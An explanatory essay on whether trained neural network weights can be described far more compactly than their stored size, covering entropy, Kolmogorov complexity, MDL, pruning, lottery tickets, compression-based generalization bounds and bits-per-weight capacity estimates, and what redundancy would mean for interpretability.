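# Are trained neural network weights close to minimal, and what would redundancy mean for interpretability?

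## What it means for a network's weights to be minimal

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into a prediction. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit in one layer affects each unit in the next. The weights start out random. A training algorithm then repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. The trained weights are stored in large tables called matrices.

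Researchers disagree about how much of the file storing a network's weights is necessary. Some think a far shorter description would work as well, and others think training uses most of the file's capacity. The disagreement bears on whether people can understand networks, because a shorter description seems possible only if the weights follow some pattern.

File size alone is a poor guide to how much information a network holds. Engineers commonly store each weight of a language model as a 16-bit number, which is one of 2^16 = 65,536 patterns of zeros and ones. A model with 8 billion weights then takes up 8 billion × 16 = 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes (GB) at eight bits to the byte. Storing the same weights at 32 bits each would double the file size without changing the network's behaviour.

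The phrase "giant inscrutable matrices" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of the research institute MIRI, and was common on the forum LessWrong by the time of the 2023 essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*. The question has practical consequences for inspecting AI systems. If the weights have no structure that would allow a shorter description, an inspector who wants to know what a system is planning has only the raw numbers to go on.

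### Loss and entropy

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. If that probability was 1/8, the loss is −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits, or 2.08 nats with natural logarithms. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text and report it in bits or nats per token.

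*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) starts from Claude Shannon's result that two people who hold the same model can use it to send data in a number of bits equal to the summed loss, plus at most one bit for the whole sequence. A model with a loss of 3 bits per token can therefore compress a million tokens of similar text to about 3 million bits. This allows a direct comparison between the number of bits needed to describe a model and the number it saves when sending data.

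Entropy is the least average number of bits per symbol that any code needs for draws from a given distribution:

H(X) = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x))

Suppose an alphabet has four letters that occur with frequencies 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A fixed-length code uses two bits for each letter. A code that writes them as 0, 10, 110 and 111 uses 1.75 bits per letter on average, which equals the entropy, so no code can have a lower average.

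The same calculation applies to weights if we treat each of the 65,536 possible patterns as a letter. If all the patterns were equally common, the entropy would be 16 bits and a code that handles weights one at a time would save no space. If a few patterns were common enough to lower the entropy to 12 bits, for example, the 8 billion weights would fit into 96 billion bits, or 12 GB, and the receiver could still recover every bit of the original. This is called lossless compression. Lossy compression permanently discards some of the original to make the file smaller. Princeton AI Lab's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* gives zip files as an example of lossless compression and JPEG images as an example of lossy compression.

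Entropy is a property of a distribution, while a file is a single object, so entropy can fail to show how simple a file is. For example, in a string that alternates 0101… for a million digits, half the digits are ones. The entropy is therefore one bit per digit when each digit is treated separately, and a code that works one digit at a time saves nothing, even though a few words are enough to describe the whole string.

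### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov complexity closes that gap by dropping the distribution. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is a fixed general-purpose computer, p is a program for it and |p| is the program's length in bits. The alternating string has a million digits, but an 18-character (144-bit) line, `print("01"*500000)`, produces it. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* that the choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. No general procedure can compute K, but the length of any program that produces the string is an upper limit on it.

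Under this definition, a single file is random if no program much shorter than the file prints it. Nearly all strings are random in this sense, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a counting argument for this. There are 2^n strings of n bits but at most 2^(n−c) programs that are at least c bits shorter, so the chance that n fair coin flips produce a string that can be shortened by c bits is at most about 2^(−c). For c = 20, that is about one in a million. Saving just 20 bits on a file of 128 billion bits, using a method fixed in advance, would therefore be strong evidence that coin flips did not produce the file. Showing that weights are mostly redundant requires a far larger saving than showing that they are not random.

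A long run of digits can have low complexity even if an ordinary compression program can't shorten it. Finzi and colleagues draw an example from cryptography. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short starting value, the seed, into a long run of digits. If such generators are as secure as cryptographers believe, nobody without the seed can tell the digits from coin flips in any feasible amount of computing time. Yet the digits have very low complexity, because the generator and the seed are enough to reproduce them.

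### Minimum description length

Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity measure how long a description is. The minimum description length principle, or MDL, uses length to choose between models. The best model of some data is the one that minimises the bits for the model plus the bits for the data given the model:

L(D) = min over H of [ L(H) − log₂ P(D | H) ]

H is a candidate model, L(H) is the length of the message needed to send it, and the second term is the loss summed over the data. Researchers call this a two-part code because the sender transmits the model first, then the data.

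A sender wants to transmit the results of 1,000 flips of a bent coin, 900 of which came up heads. Sending the flips as they are takes 1,000 bits. If the sender first uses about 10 bits to state that heads has probability 0.9, each flip then takes 0.469 bits on average, and the total falls to about 479. The sender could also choose a "model" that lists every flip, which leaves nothing more to send but takes 1,000 bits itself. A more complicated model reduces the total only if it shortens the encoded data by more than it adds to the model's length.

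The sum is quite different for a language model. Suppose, for illustration, that the 8 billion weights were trained on 10 trillion tokens of text and reach a loss of 3 bits per token. The data term is then 30 trillion bits, and the model term, at 16 bits per weight, is 128 billion, or about 0.4% of the total. A few extra bits in the weights can reduce the total even if they improve predictions only slightly, because the improvement is added up over 10 trillion tokens.

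The length of the model term depends on how the weights are written down. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, note that the sender has to round the weights to some precision before sending them, and that the choice of precision shifts the balance between the two terms. Shaw and colleagues object more broadly that each scheme for writing weights captures some kinds of regularity and misses others. Their theoretical remedy is to replace L(H) with K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes the same function as the network. The resulting code is at most a constant longer than any other two-part code, but nobody can minimise it exactly.

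### The prequential code

A sender can avoid writing the weights down at all. The prequential code, whose basic idea *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces to work by Dawid in 1984, has the sender and the receiver train identical copies of a network as the data arrive. They agree beforehand on the program, the starting weights and the training procedure. The sender encodes the first item with the untrained network's prediction. The receiver decodes it, and both sides train on it. The sender encodes the second item with the updated network, and so on to the end. The cost is

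L_preq = Σ −log₂ p_i(x_i), where p_i is the model after training on items 1 to i−1.

A toy predictor that counts digits shows how the bits add up. It gives a one the probability (ones so far + 1) / (digits so far + 2). If the data is 1,000 ones in a row, the successive probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and their product is 1/1,001. Encoding the whole string therefore takes log₂ 1,001 bits, or just under 10. The first 31 digits take 5 bits, and the other 969 together take about the same, because by then the predictor gives a one a probability close to 1. After decoding the string, the receiver also has the trained predictor, which the sender never transmitted.

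Blier and Ollivier measured how much this matters for real networks. They used two standard image datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They assumed the receiver already has the pictures and lacks only the labels. Without a model, sending each label takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits.

| How the sender transmits the labels | MNIST (thousand bits) | CIFAR-10 (thousand bits) |
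|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part code, weights at 32 bits | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Two-part code, compressed weights | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Prequential code | 4.10 | 45.3 |

On MNIST, sending a network's 32-bit weights takes more than 40 times as many bits as sending the labels with no model. Even the compressed networks that Blier and Ollivier took from earlier work need twice as many. These figures for the two-part codes count only the weights, so the true totals are higher. The prequential code needs only 2% of the no-model length, with a network that labels 99.5% of unseen test images correctly. The weights seemed to require so many bits only because the sender was transmitting them number by number.

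It is harder to say what share of the prequential total describes the model. Yang and colleagues subtract the bits needed to encode the data with the final trained network and call the remainder the regret. In the toy case, the final predictor would need about 1.4 bits for the 1,000 ones, which leaves a regret of roughly 8.5 bits. The regret is the area between the training loss curve and its final level, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) also describes it. Finzi and colleagues use the same subtraction but acknowledge that it is a heuristic, since both quantities are upper bounds and the difference between two upper bounds need not bound anything. Yang and colleagues prove that the expected regret does bound the description length of the trained weights, averaged over the weights that the training procedure tends to produce. Their proof covers only networks that fit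 their training labels almost perfectly, which excludes a language model that still has a loss of 3 bits per token on its training text.

### Three questions in one word

Asking whether trained weights are close to minimal can mean at least three things, and the answers can differ by a factor of hundreds or more.

**The shortest exact copy** is the smallest file from which all 128 billion bits of the original can be recovered, including digits that make no difference to any prediction. Lossless compression gives upper limits on its size, and the 12 GB in the entropy example would be one.

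**The shortest description of anything that behaves the same.** Here the weights themselves can change. What has to stay put is the loss, within a tolerance, which is the increase in loss that one accepts when replacing the network with a shorter description. If ε is the tolerance and d is any description from which a computer can make predictions, the quantity is

min { |d| : loss(d) ≤ loss(original weights) + ε }

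The description d might be a rounded copy of the weights, a smaller network or an ordinary program. The network's redundancy is the difference between the 128 billion bits in storage and the length of the shortest d that meets the tolerance, so a redundancy figure means little without the tolerance.

Even at a tolerance of zero, describing a network's behaviour takes fewer bits than copying its weights exactly. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with all the weights that lead into and out of them, changes the file but not the function. A layer with 4,096 such units allows 4,096! orderings, and specifying one of them takes about 43,000 bits, which an exact copy must include but a description of the behaviour can omit. That saving is trivial next to 128 billion bits, but others of the same kind are larger. If a network multiplies a signal by one weight and then by another, and uses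 neither weight for anything else, only their product matters, so weights of 2 and 3 have the same effect as 1 and 6. All the pairs with the same product form a valley along which the loss stays flat, and the description doesn't need to specify a position in it. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) attributes the compressibility of neural networks mainly to flat directions like these, and less to how steeply the loss curves in other directions.

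Engineers have three common methods for finding shorter descriptions within a tolerance:

- Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. With 16 values a weight takes 4 bits, and the example network shrinks from 16 GB to 4 GB.
- Pruning sets weights to zero, or removes whole units and layers. If half the weights go, the rest take 8 GB, plus 1 GB for a plain map of which ones remain.
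- Distillation trains a smaller network to imitate the outputs of the larger one. A student with 1 billion weights at 16 bits takes 2 GB.

Whether the result counts as "the same" network depends on how much extra loss is tolerable, which varies with the purpose. An engineer fitting a model onto a phone may accept a noticeable rise in loss. The MDL standard is much stricter for the example network. Quantizing from 16 bits to 4 saves 96 billion bits, or slightly less than 0.01 bits for each of the 10 trillion training tokens, so the rounding shortens the total description only if it raises the loss by less than that.

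Someone who has the training code, random seed and training data can rerun the training and get an identical copy of the weights, provided the hardware repeats every arithmetic step in the same order. Together, the code, seed and data make up a program that prints the weights, so their combined length is another upper limit on the weights' Kolmogorov complexity.

A recipe can be very short. Before training, the example's 128 billion bits come from a pseudorandom generator, so a seed and a few lines of code will reproduce them. The recipe is also short for AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules and from games against itself. A language model's recipe, though, includes the training text. With illustrative figures of 10 trillion tokens and 3 bits per token, that text takes 30 trillion bits (3,750 GB) even after compression with the trained model itself, and so is over 230 times the size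 of the weights. At 3 bits per token, the recipe is longer than the weights for any training text above about 43 billion tokens. Finzi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory, that the structure a model can learn from a typical dataset is orders of magnitude smaller than the unpredictable remainder.

All this assumes that the receiver starts with nothing. A receiver who already has the training text needs only the code and the seed, so the shortest description of the weights may be a few million bits or less. The tiny MNIST figures similarly assume that the receiver already has the images.

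### From compressible to understandable

People argue that because the weights can be compressed, they contain regularities, so they are not random, and therefore people can understand them.

If lossless compression shrinks a network's weights, then almost by definition the weights contain a pattern. That inference is less safe for lossy compression. Rounding 8 billion 16-bit numbers to 4 bits each produces a 4 GB file whether the numbers came from training or from coin flips. If the network still works after rounding, its predictions do not depend on the fine digits. This is a fact about the function the network computes, and it does not show that there is a pattern in the digits that remain.

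None of the definitions supplies the third step, which is the one that matters to inspectors. Kolmogorov complexity counts every program that produces the right output, including programs that no person could follow, and MDL favours short models whether or not anybody can explain why they work. Even so, Blier and Ollivier quote the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's hypothesis that "comprehension is compression", which is appealing because a physical law is a short description of many observations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations its weights carry out, hope for something similar. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the ambition as reading a network the way one reads a computer program.

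## The case that trained networks are mostly redundant

Some researchers believe that what a trained network computes has a far shorter description than its weights. The writer Gwern, who keeps a reading list called the *‘NN sparsity’ directory*, holds that networks have orders of magnitude more weights than their tasks require. His evidence is that engineers regularly make smaller or faster networks that do the same job. He also points out the puzzle that these smaller networks usually can't reach the same performance when trained from scratch. A large network seems to be necessary during training, even if a smaller one can do the same job afterward.

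A common answer is that the extra weights help training find a good solution. Training adjusts all the weights at once to lower the loss, and a network with more weights has more ways to keep lowering it where a smaller one might get stuck. It also has more settings that fit the data, and some of those are simple. On this view, a larger network predicts better because training has more possible solutions to find, and the one it finds may be no more complicated than a small network's. If so, the success of large networks is not evidence that they are complex.

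Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University has developed this idea with several groups of co-authors. Their papers support two claims. The stronger is that, for a fixed set of training data, a larger network ends up with a simpler solution. The weaker is that the solution's complexity grows with network size, but more slowly than the number of weights. If either is true, the redundant share of a network rises with scale.

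### What pruning showed

The oldest evidence comes from deleting weights. In 1989 Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla introduced Optimal Brain Damage, a method that estimates, for each weight w, how much the loss would rise if that weight were set to zero. A trained network is near a minimum of the loss, where the slope is close to zero, so the estimate depends on the curvature h, as ½·h·w². A large weight can therefore be harmless to remove if the loss is flat in its direction. The researchers deleted the weights with the lowest estimates and retrained the rest, cutting a network that read handwritten digits to about a quarter of its original number of weights.

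Misha Denil and colleagues showed in 2013 that many of a network's weights can be predicted from the others. In a network that processes images, the weights leading into a unit often form a smooth pattern, so a few of them are enough to predict the rest. In the best case, the team predicted over 95% of a network's weights with no loss of accuracy.

In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin asked why small networks are hard to train. They trained a network, removed a fraction of its weights, choosing those closest to zero, reset the remaining weights to their values before training, and trained again. After several rounds, small image networks often matched their original accuracy with less than 10–20% of their original weights. When the remaining connections were given new random values instead, the networks learned more slowly and were less accurate. Frankle and Carbin concluded that a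 large random network contains small subnetworks whose starting values happen to suit the task, and called this the lottery ticket hypothesis.

The hypothesis fits well with the idea of a larger search. Suppose only 10 of a layer's weights are useful. A layer with 100 weights contains about 17 trillion different sets of 10. Doubling the layer to 200 weights gives training about 1,300 times as many candidate sets, but specifying the useful one takes only about 10 more bits.

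Finding a winning ticket this way requires training the full network several times, so it is an inefficient way to compress a network. Sceptics also suspect that networks which lose most of their weights without harm were trained too little to use their capacity, or that the researchers were too lenient in judging that no harm was done. Results from small image networks don't establish whether large language models could be pruned as heavily without harm.

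Frankle and Carbin's result also does not show what the rest of a wide network does. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021) studied this question at the level of single units. They trained several kinds of image network at widths from a quarter to four times the standard, and counted two kinds of dispensable unit, prunable and redundant. A unit is prunable if deleting it has little effect on the output. It is redundant if its activity is a weighted sum of the activity of other units in its layer, so that a narrower layer could do the same work. To count prunable units, they deleted units at random until 20% of the network's answers on test images had changed. To count redundant units, they found how many independent patterns of activity accounted for 95% of the variation in a layer.

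In the networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each doubling of width multiplied the number of prunable units by 3.2 to 3.9. The number of redundant units grew by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2, about as fast as the network. Across all the experiments, at least one of these two types of unit grew faster than the network.

This supports the weaker claim but counts against the bolder one, because the number of other units also grew with width, though it less than doubled. Suppose a layer has 100 units, 10 of them prunable. If doubling the width multiplies the prunable units by 3.5, the new layer has 35 prunable units and 165 others, up from 90. The prunable share has risen from 10% to 17.5%, but the layer has gained only 25 prunable units and 75 others. Allowing one answer in five to change is also a generous tolerance.

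Casper and colleagues also trained networks on images with random labels, which a network can only memorise. Wider networks had more dispensable units there too, and the number of redundant ones still more than doubled each time the width doubled. So redundancy among units does not show that a network has found a simple solution. It doesn't make the units easier to interpret either. When the researchers generated pictures of what each unit responds to, the pictures from narrow networks were not consistently clearer than those from wide ones.

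### Flat directions and effective dimension

Wilson's group looks for simplicity in the shape of the loss instead of in single weights or units. A weight takes few bits to describe if the network tolerates a large error in it. Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1. If it can move by 0.1 either way without raising the loss beyond a set tolerance, ten possible values are enough, and specifying one takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. If it can move by only 0.001, a thousand values are needed, which takes about 10 bits. A network in a broad, flat region of the loss therefore has a shorter description than one in a narrow minimum.

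Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, used this to explain double descent, in which a network's loss on new data often falls, then rises, then falls again as the network gets wider. The rise comes near the width at which the network can only just fit its training data, where the fit depends on precise settings of the weights. In wider networks, flat regions take up a much greater volume of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to end up in one.

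They measured flatness with a quantity called effective dimension, which David MacKay had applied to neural networks in 1992:

N_eff = Σ λ_i / (λ_i + z)

Each λ_i is an eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and gives the curvature of the loss along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The constant z sets what counts as high curvature. A direction with a curvature of 99z adds 0.99 to the sum, and one with a curvature of z/99 adds 0.01, so the total is roughly the number of directions that the training data has determined.

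In a network small enough to examine fully, moving the weights in most directions had little effect on its classifications. Maddox and colleagues trained a classifier with 2,181 weights on 1,000 points in a plane. When they moved the weights along the 500 flattest directions by half the length of the whole weight vector, every point kept its label. Moving the weights about a hundredth as far along the three steepest directions changed the classifier substantially. In an image network with about 62,000 weights, they moved the weights along directions outside the steepest 200, and over 99% of the images kept their classification.

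The main result comes from larger networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Among networks that had fitted their training data, the wider ones had a lower effective dimension and did better on new images. The correlation between effective dimension and loss on new images was 0.94. This seems to directly support the bolder claim that adding weights makes the solution simpler.

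The calculation behind it has a serious weakness, however. Computing every eigenvalue is impractical for a large network, so the researchers estimated only about the 100 largest. No term in the sum can exceed 1, so the result can't exceed about 100 even for a network with a million weights. They acknowledge that this makes the estimates "somewhat biased" but expect the missing eigenvalues to contribute very little. That could be wrong if there are many small ones. A million directions with a curvature of z/100 would together add about 9,900 to the sum, far more than the largest eigenvalues could. The researchers therefore tracked how sharply the loss curves in its most curved directions as width changes. This may well predict performance on new data, but it doesn't measure how many directions the network uses.

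They did compute all the eigenvalues for some toy networks with at most 6,000 weights. In these networks, effective dimension followed the loss on new data as they varied depth, but declined only slowly or changed little as they varied width. Performance also correlates with measures other than curvature. The logarithm of the path-norm, which is computed from the sizes of the weights alone, had the same correlation with the loss across widths as effective dimension did, 0.94.

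The result also may not carry over to language models. Maddox and colleagues prove that a linear model with k weights and n < k data points has at least k − n directions in which the weights can move without changing any prediction on the training data. Image networks often have more weights than training images, so it is unsurprising that they have many such directions. Developers usually train language models on many more tokens than the models have weights, and in that case the theorem doesn't guarantee any.

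### How a short description becomes a guarantee

A second strand of Wilson's work measures simplicity in bits, as the size of the smallest file that could hold a working network. The aim is to prove that the network has not merely memorised its training data. Shorter descriptions give tighter generalization bounds, which are limits on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data.

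If a model is chosen before seeing any data and its average loss is then measured on m documents drawn at random, Hoeffding's inequality says the chance that the measured loss is more than t below the true average is at most exp(−2mt²/Δ²), where Δ is the range of values the loss can take. This bound doesn't apply directly to a trained model, because training uses the documents to select the model from so many candidates that some would have a low measured loss by chance.

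The solution is to divide up the permitted risk of error in advance. If the total is δ, a model that takes C bits to describe gets a share of δ·2^(−C). These shares add up to no more than δ as long as no description is the beginning of another. Setting the chance in the inequality equal to the model's share and solving for t gives a limit that holds for all the models at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

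loss on new data ≤ training loss + Δ · √( (C · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

A model with a short description gets a large share of the risk because few models can have short descriptions, so there are few chances for one of them to fit the data by luck.

For language models, the formula gives a useful limit only if the network can be described in far fewer bits than its weights take up. With 124 million weights at 16 bits each, 10 million training documents and a Δ of 16 bits, the square-root term adds about 133 bits per token. A model that guesses at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of only 15.6 bits, so a limit that high is useless. Getting the added term down to 1 bit would require describing the whole network in about 113,000 bits, or 14 kilobytes, instead of 248 megabytes.

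Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first useful limits of this kind for language models by training networks in compressed form from the start. Their method, SubLoRA, begins with random weights that a receiver can regenerate from a seed. Training adjusts only a short list of numbers. A fixed random projection expands this list into pairs of thin matrices, and the product of each pair is added to one of the network's larger matrices. The list is then rounded to a few levels and losslessly compressed. Because the receiver can rebuild everything else, only the compressed list and a few settings count towards C.

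For a network of 124 million weights, they proved that the loss on new documents is at most 12.12 bits per token, which is better than random guessing. They also reported that larger networks are more compressible and have lower proven limits on loss with the same training data, which would again support the bolder claim.

The networks that Lotfi and colleagues compressed barely work, though. The one behind the 12.12 figure has a measured loss of 10.53 bits per token on unseen text, compared with 4.35 for a network of the same design trained normally. A loss of 4.35 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, and 10.53 bits to choosing among nearly 1,500. They acknowledge that the compressed network's text is often ungrammatical. Their result therefore shows redundancy only if we accept over 6 bits of extra loss per token, which no user of a language model would.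 It does establish their main point, that even a very short description can capture regularities that hold beyond the training text.

A sevenfold increase in network size also made almost no difference. The limit falls from 12.12 bits at 124 million weights to 12.01 at 849 million, with the lowest value, 11.95, at a size in between. A similar limit, on how often the right token is missing from the network's top 100 guesses, rises slightly from 58.3% to 58.9%. The researchers tuned the smallest network carefully and the larger ones only lightly, so the larger ones could probably do better.

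A follow-up paper, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), counts each token as a data point instead of each document. A document often has thousands of tokens, so the number under the square root falls sharply, and the description can be much longer without loosening the bound.

### Networks with 20 training tokens per weight

Finzi, Kapoor, Wilson and colleagues (2025) build on the token-by-token approach in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*. The document-level limits required compressing models by a factor of more than 100, which they say "cripples model performance". Their own limits apply to ordinary language models after mild rounding, so they bear more directly on whether networks that work well are redundant.

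They studied Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, because its developers published the training text and many intermediate copies of the weights. From each model's training run, they picked the copy that had been trained on about 20 tokens per weight. Loss for a fixed amount of computing is lowest at roughly that ratio, a finding known as the Chinchilla scaling law after a DeepMind model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested this law under various changes to the analysis and found that it still holds.

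Let r be the length of the network's description in nats, divided by the number of training tokens. The limit then has this form:

loss on new tokens ≤ training loss + r · ln V + Σ · √r + √(2r) + quantization gap

V is the vocabulary size, and Σ measures how widely the loss varies from token to token. The √(2r) term is the penalty for limiting the worst possible loss on any one token. The quantization gap is the rise in loss from rounding the weights.

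At 3 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, r is about 0.1. For a typical network, the four added terms are then about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, or 1.8 in total. The training loss is around 2 nats and random guessing gives a loss of about 11, so the guarantee is far from exact but still informative for a network that people could use.

Because the ratio of tokens to weights is fixed, r and the two largest terms stay the same as the networks grow. The limit improves with size only because the other two terms shrink. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues rounded the Pythia weights to 4 bits and found that the quantization gap falls with size, so larger networks lose less from rounding. The effect was fairly weak with the rounding method they used. They left out the 12-billion-weight model because it failed to quantize properly.

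They also give a theoretical reason to expect the trend. If the curvature of the loss falls off quickly enough from the steepest directions to the flattest, rounding error should do less damage in a larger network. The curvatures they measured do fall off quickly enough, though the rounding procedure in the proof takes too much computation to run.

None of this shows that networks are mostly redundant. A description at 4 bits per weight is a quarter the size of the usual 16-bit file, but it still grows in direct proportion to the number of weights. To get a description that grows more slowly, the researchers used the prequential code. They estimated the information in the weights by the regret, which is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. This area is calculated from how the loss fell during training, without using the number of weights.

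For the Pythia models, they found that this area is about 600,000 · √N bits, where N is the number of weights. A network with 100 times as many weights would therefore hold only about 10 times as much information, even though it trained on 100 times as much text. This is the best evidence for the weaker claim, that complexity grows more slowly than size. It doesn't support the bolder claim, because the total amount of information still rises.

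The estimate does not reveal any redundancy in the Pythia models. At 1 billion weights it gives 19 bits per weight, which is more than a 16-bit file uses. For every model in the family it is higher than the 4 bits per weight that rounding achieves. The two methods would give the same size at around 20 billion weights according to the paper's text, or 30 billion according to its chart caption. The case for large savings therefore depends on extrapolating to networks larger than those the researchers measured. The researchers also know of no practical compression scheme that would reach the estimated size, and say that their argument does not explain why the information grows so slowly.

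### How many bits per weight?

A published formula for the loss makes it possible to extend the estimate to larger networks and longer training. In the 2022 work that produced the Chinchilla law, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the final loss of over 400 language models with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no model could avoid. If the same formula describes the loss during a single run, the terms with E and A stay constant throughout and drop out of the subtraction. The area above the final loss is then

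∫₀^D (B/x^β − B/D^β) dx = B · D^(1−β) · β/(1−β) nats

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues state this result without the constant B, which doesn't affect the growth rate but is needed to count bits.

Hoffmann's constants fitted the data poorly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found this by recovering the data for 240 of the models from the colours of the points in a published chart and fitting the formula again. A lead author on the 2022 paper confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The new fit gives B = 2,085 and β = 0.3658, compared with 410.7 and 0.2849 originally.

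A network with 50 billion weights trained on 1 trillion tokens has 20 training tokens per weight. With the new constants, D^(1−β) is about 41 million and β/(1−β) is 0.577. Multiplying these together and then by B gives 49 billion nats, or 71 billion bits. That is 1.4 bits per weight, less than a tenth of the 16 bits each weight takes up in a 16-bit file.

Developers often train a smaller network on far more than 20 tokens per weight, because a small network takes less compute to run. For 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, the same calculation gives 394 billion bits, or 49 bits per weight.

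| Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight | Bits per weight, constants of Besiroglu and colleagues | Bits per weight, Hoffmann's constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 1 trillion | 20 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 8 billion | 160 billion | 20 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 49 | 78 |

A 16-bit weight can't hold 49 bits. The area under the loss curve counts everything that training had to supply before the predictions reached their final quality, and it may be much larger than the shortest description of the finished weights. For example, a network that learns a simple rule slowly produces a large area. So the 49-bit figure doesn't show that the 8-billion-weight network is full. But it also provides no evidence of spare room in small networks with very long training, because the file already limits each weight to 16 bits. The opposing view depends mainly on whether such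 networks fill their spare capacity.

The first and last rows of the table are extrapolations. Hoffmann's models had between 70 million and about 16 billion weights and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, so 15 trillion tokens is 30 times the longest run behind the formula. In one test in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. The constant B is also uncertain, with a standard error of 1,293 on an estimate of 2,085.

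The formula's estimates may also be too low, because it describes loss at the end of complete runs, and the loss partway through a longer run is probably higher. At 8 billion weights and 20 tokens per weight, the curve that Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues fitted to real training runs gives 6.7 bits per weight, more than twice the 2.8 in the table. At 50 billion weights, their curve gives 2.7 bits instead of 1.4, which would still leave over 80% of a 16-bit file redundant. For the 8-billion-weight network trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula's estimate would have to be three times too high for the true figure to equal the size of the file.

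## The case that trained networks use most of their capacity

People who doubt that networks are mostly redundant argue that there is almost always some way to predict text a little better. A useful general algorithm might take up only a tenth of a network's weights, but training continues, and the network learns other useful algorithms with the remaining weights. Once it has no more general algorithms to learn, it can still lower the loss by using spare weights to memorise facts.

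Nothing in ordinary training keeps weights unused. The loss measures only prediction error, so storing another rare fact in a spare weight lowers it slightly, with no penalty for the extra information. A two-part code would count that information toward its total length. Developers often penalise large weights, but the penalty depends on their size, not on how much information they carry.

Text contains a huge number of separate things to learn, so a network that finds a simple way to do one of them still needs capacity for the others. This is a reply to the idea that extra weights mainly help training search for a simple solution. Even after compression, the training text can be hundreds of times larger than the file of weights. Most of that text isn't worth storing, but the network is unlikely to run out of things to learn.

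### Rules and details

The space needed to store knowledge depends on what kind of knowledge it is. A table of the products of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries of up to 20 bits each, or 20 million bits, but a one-line program can produce all of it. A list of a million people's birthdays takes about 8.5 million bits. If the dates are independent and evenly spread over the year, no program can shorten the list much, and no one can work out a deleted entry from the others.

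Much of mathematics can be derived from a few rules, while much of history and biology has to be stored fact by fact. The LessWrong user jacob_cannell argues in *All of jacob_cannell's Comments + Replies* that compressing weights helps most in domains like physics, where the same simple rules apply everywhere, and less with language and facts, because working those out again by simulating the world would take far too much computation.

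General skills may need few weights. Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li showed in 2023 that networks with under 10 million weights can write grammatical children's stories in English, though with a small vocabulary. That is about a thousandth of the weights in an 8-billion-weight network. If other general skills are similarly compact, most of a large network's weights are available for details, which don't compress.

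### Facts about invented people

To measure how much a network can hold, researchers need training data whose information content they know exactly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people. A program randomly gave each person a name, a pronoun, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study and an employer. Leaving names aside, these facts have about 2 × 10^14 possible combinations, so each person's facts amount to 47.6 bits.

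The program wrote the facts in English, choosing among 50 sentence patterns for each fact and shuffling the order. In the main experiments, each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, almost always in different words. The networks followed the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had between 1 million and 500 million weights.

To count the stored bits, Allen-Zhu and Li added up the loss on only the words that state facts, ignoring stock phrases such as "was born on". They subtracted this from the bits needed to state the facts without a network. With losses in bits, the number of stored bits per weight is

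R = N · (log₂ N₀ − ℓ_name + log₂ S₀ − ℓ_facts) / P

Here N is the number of people, N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ is the number of possible combinations of facts, and P is the number of weights. The two ℓ terms are the remaining loss per person on names and on facts. For a network that has learned 10 million people perfectly, ℓ_facts is zero. The network still can't predict which person comes next, so ℓ_name is log₂(10 million), and each name counts for only log₂(160 million / 10 million) = 4 bits. Names and facts together come to 51.6 bits per person, or 516 million bits for all 10 million people.

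After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the networks stored about 2 bits per weight at their peak, over a wide range of depths and widths. None stored more than 2.3. When the dataset contained at most 1.8 bits per weight, the networks learned nearly all of it. They could also use the facts outside the original sentences. After extra training on questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half, though networks at the limit of their capacity were somewhat less accurate.

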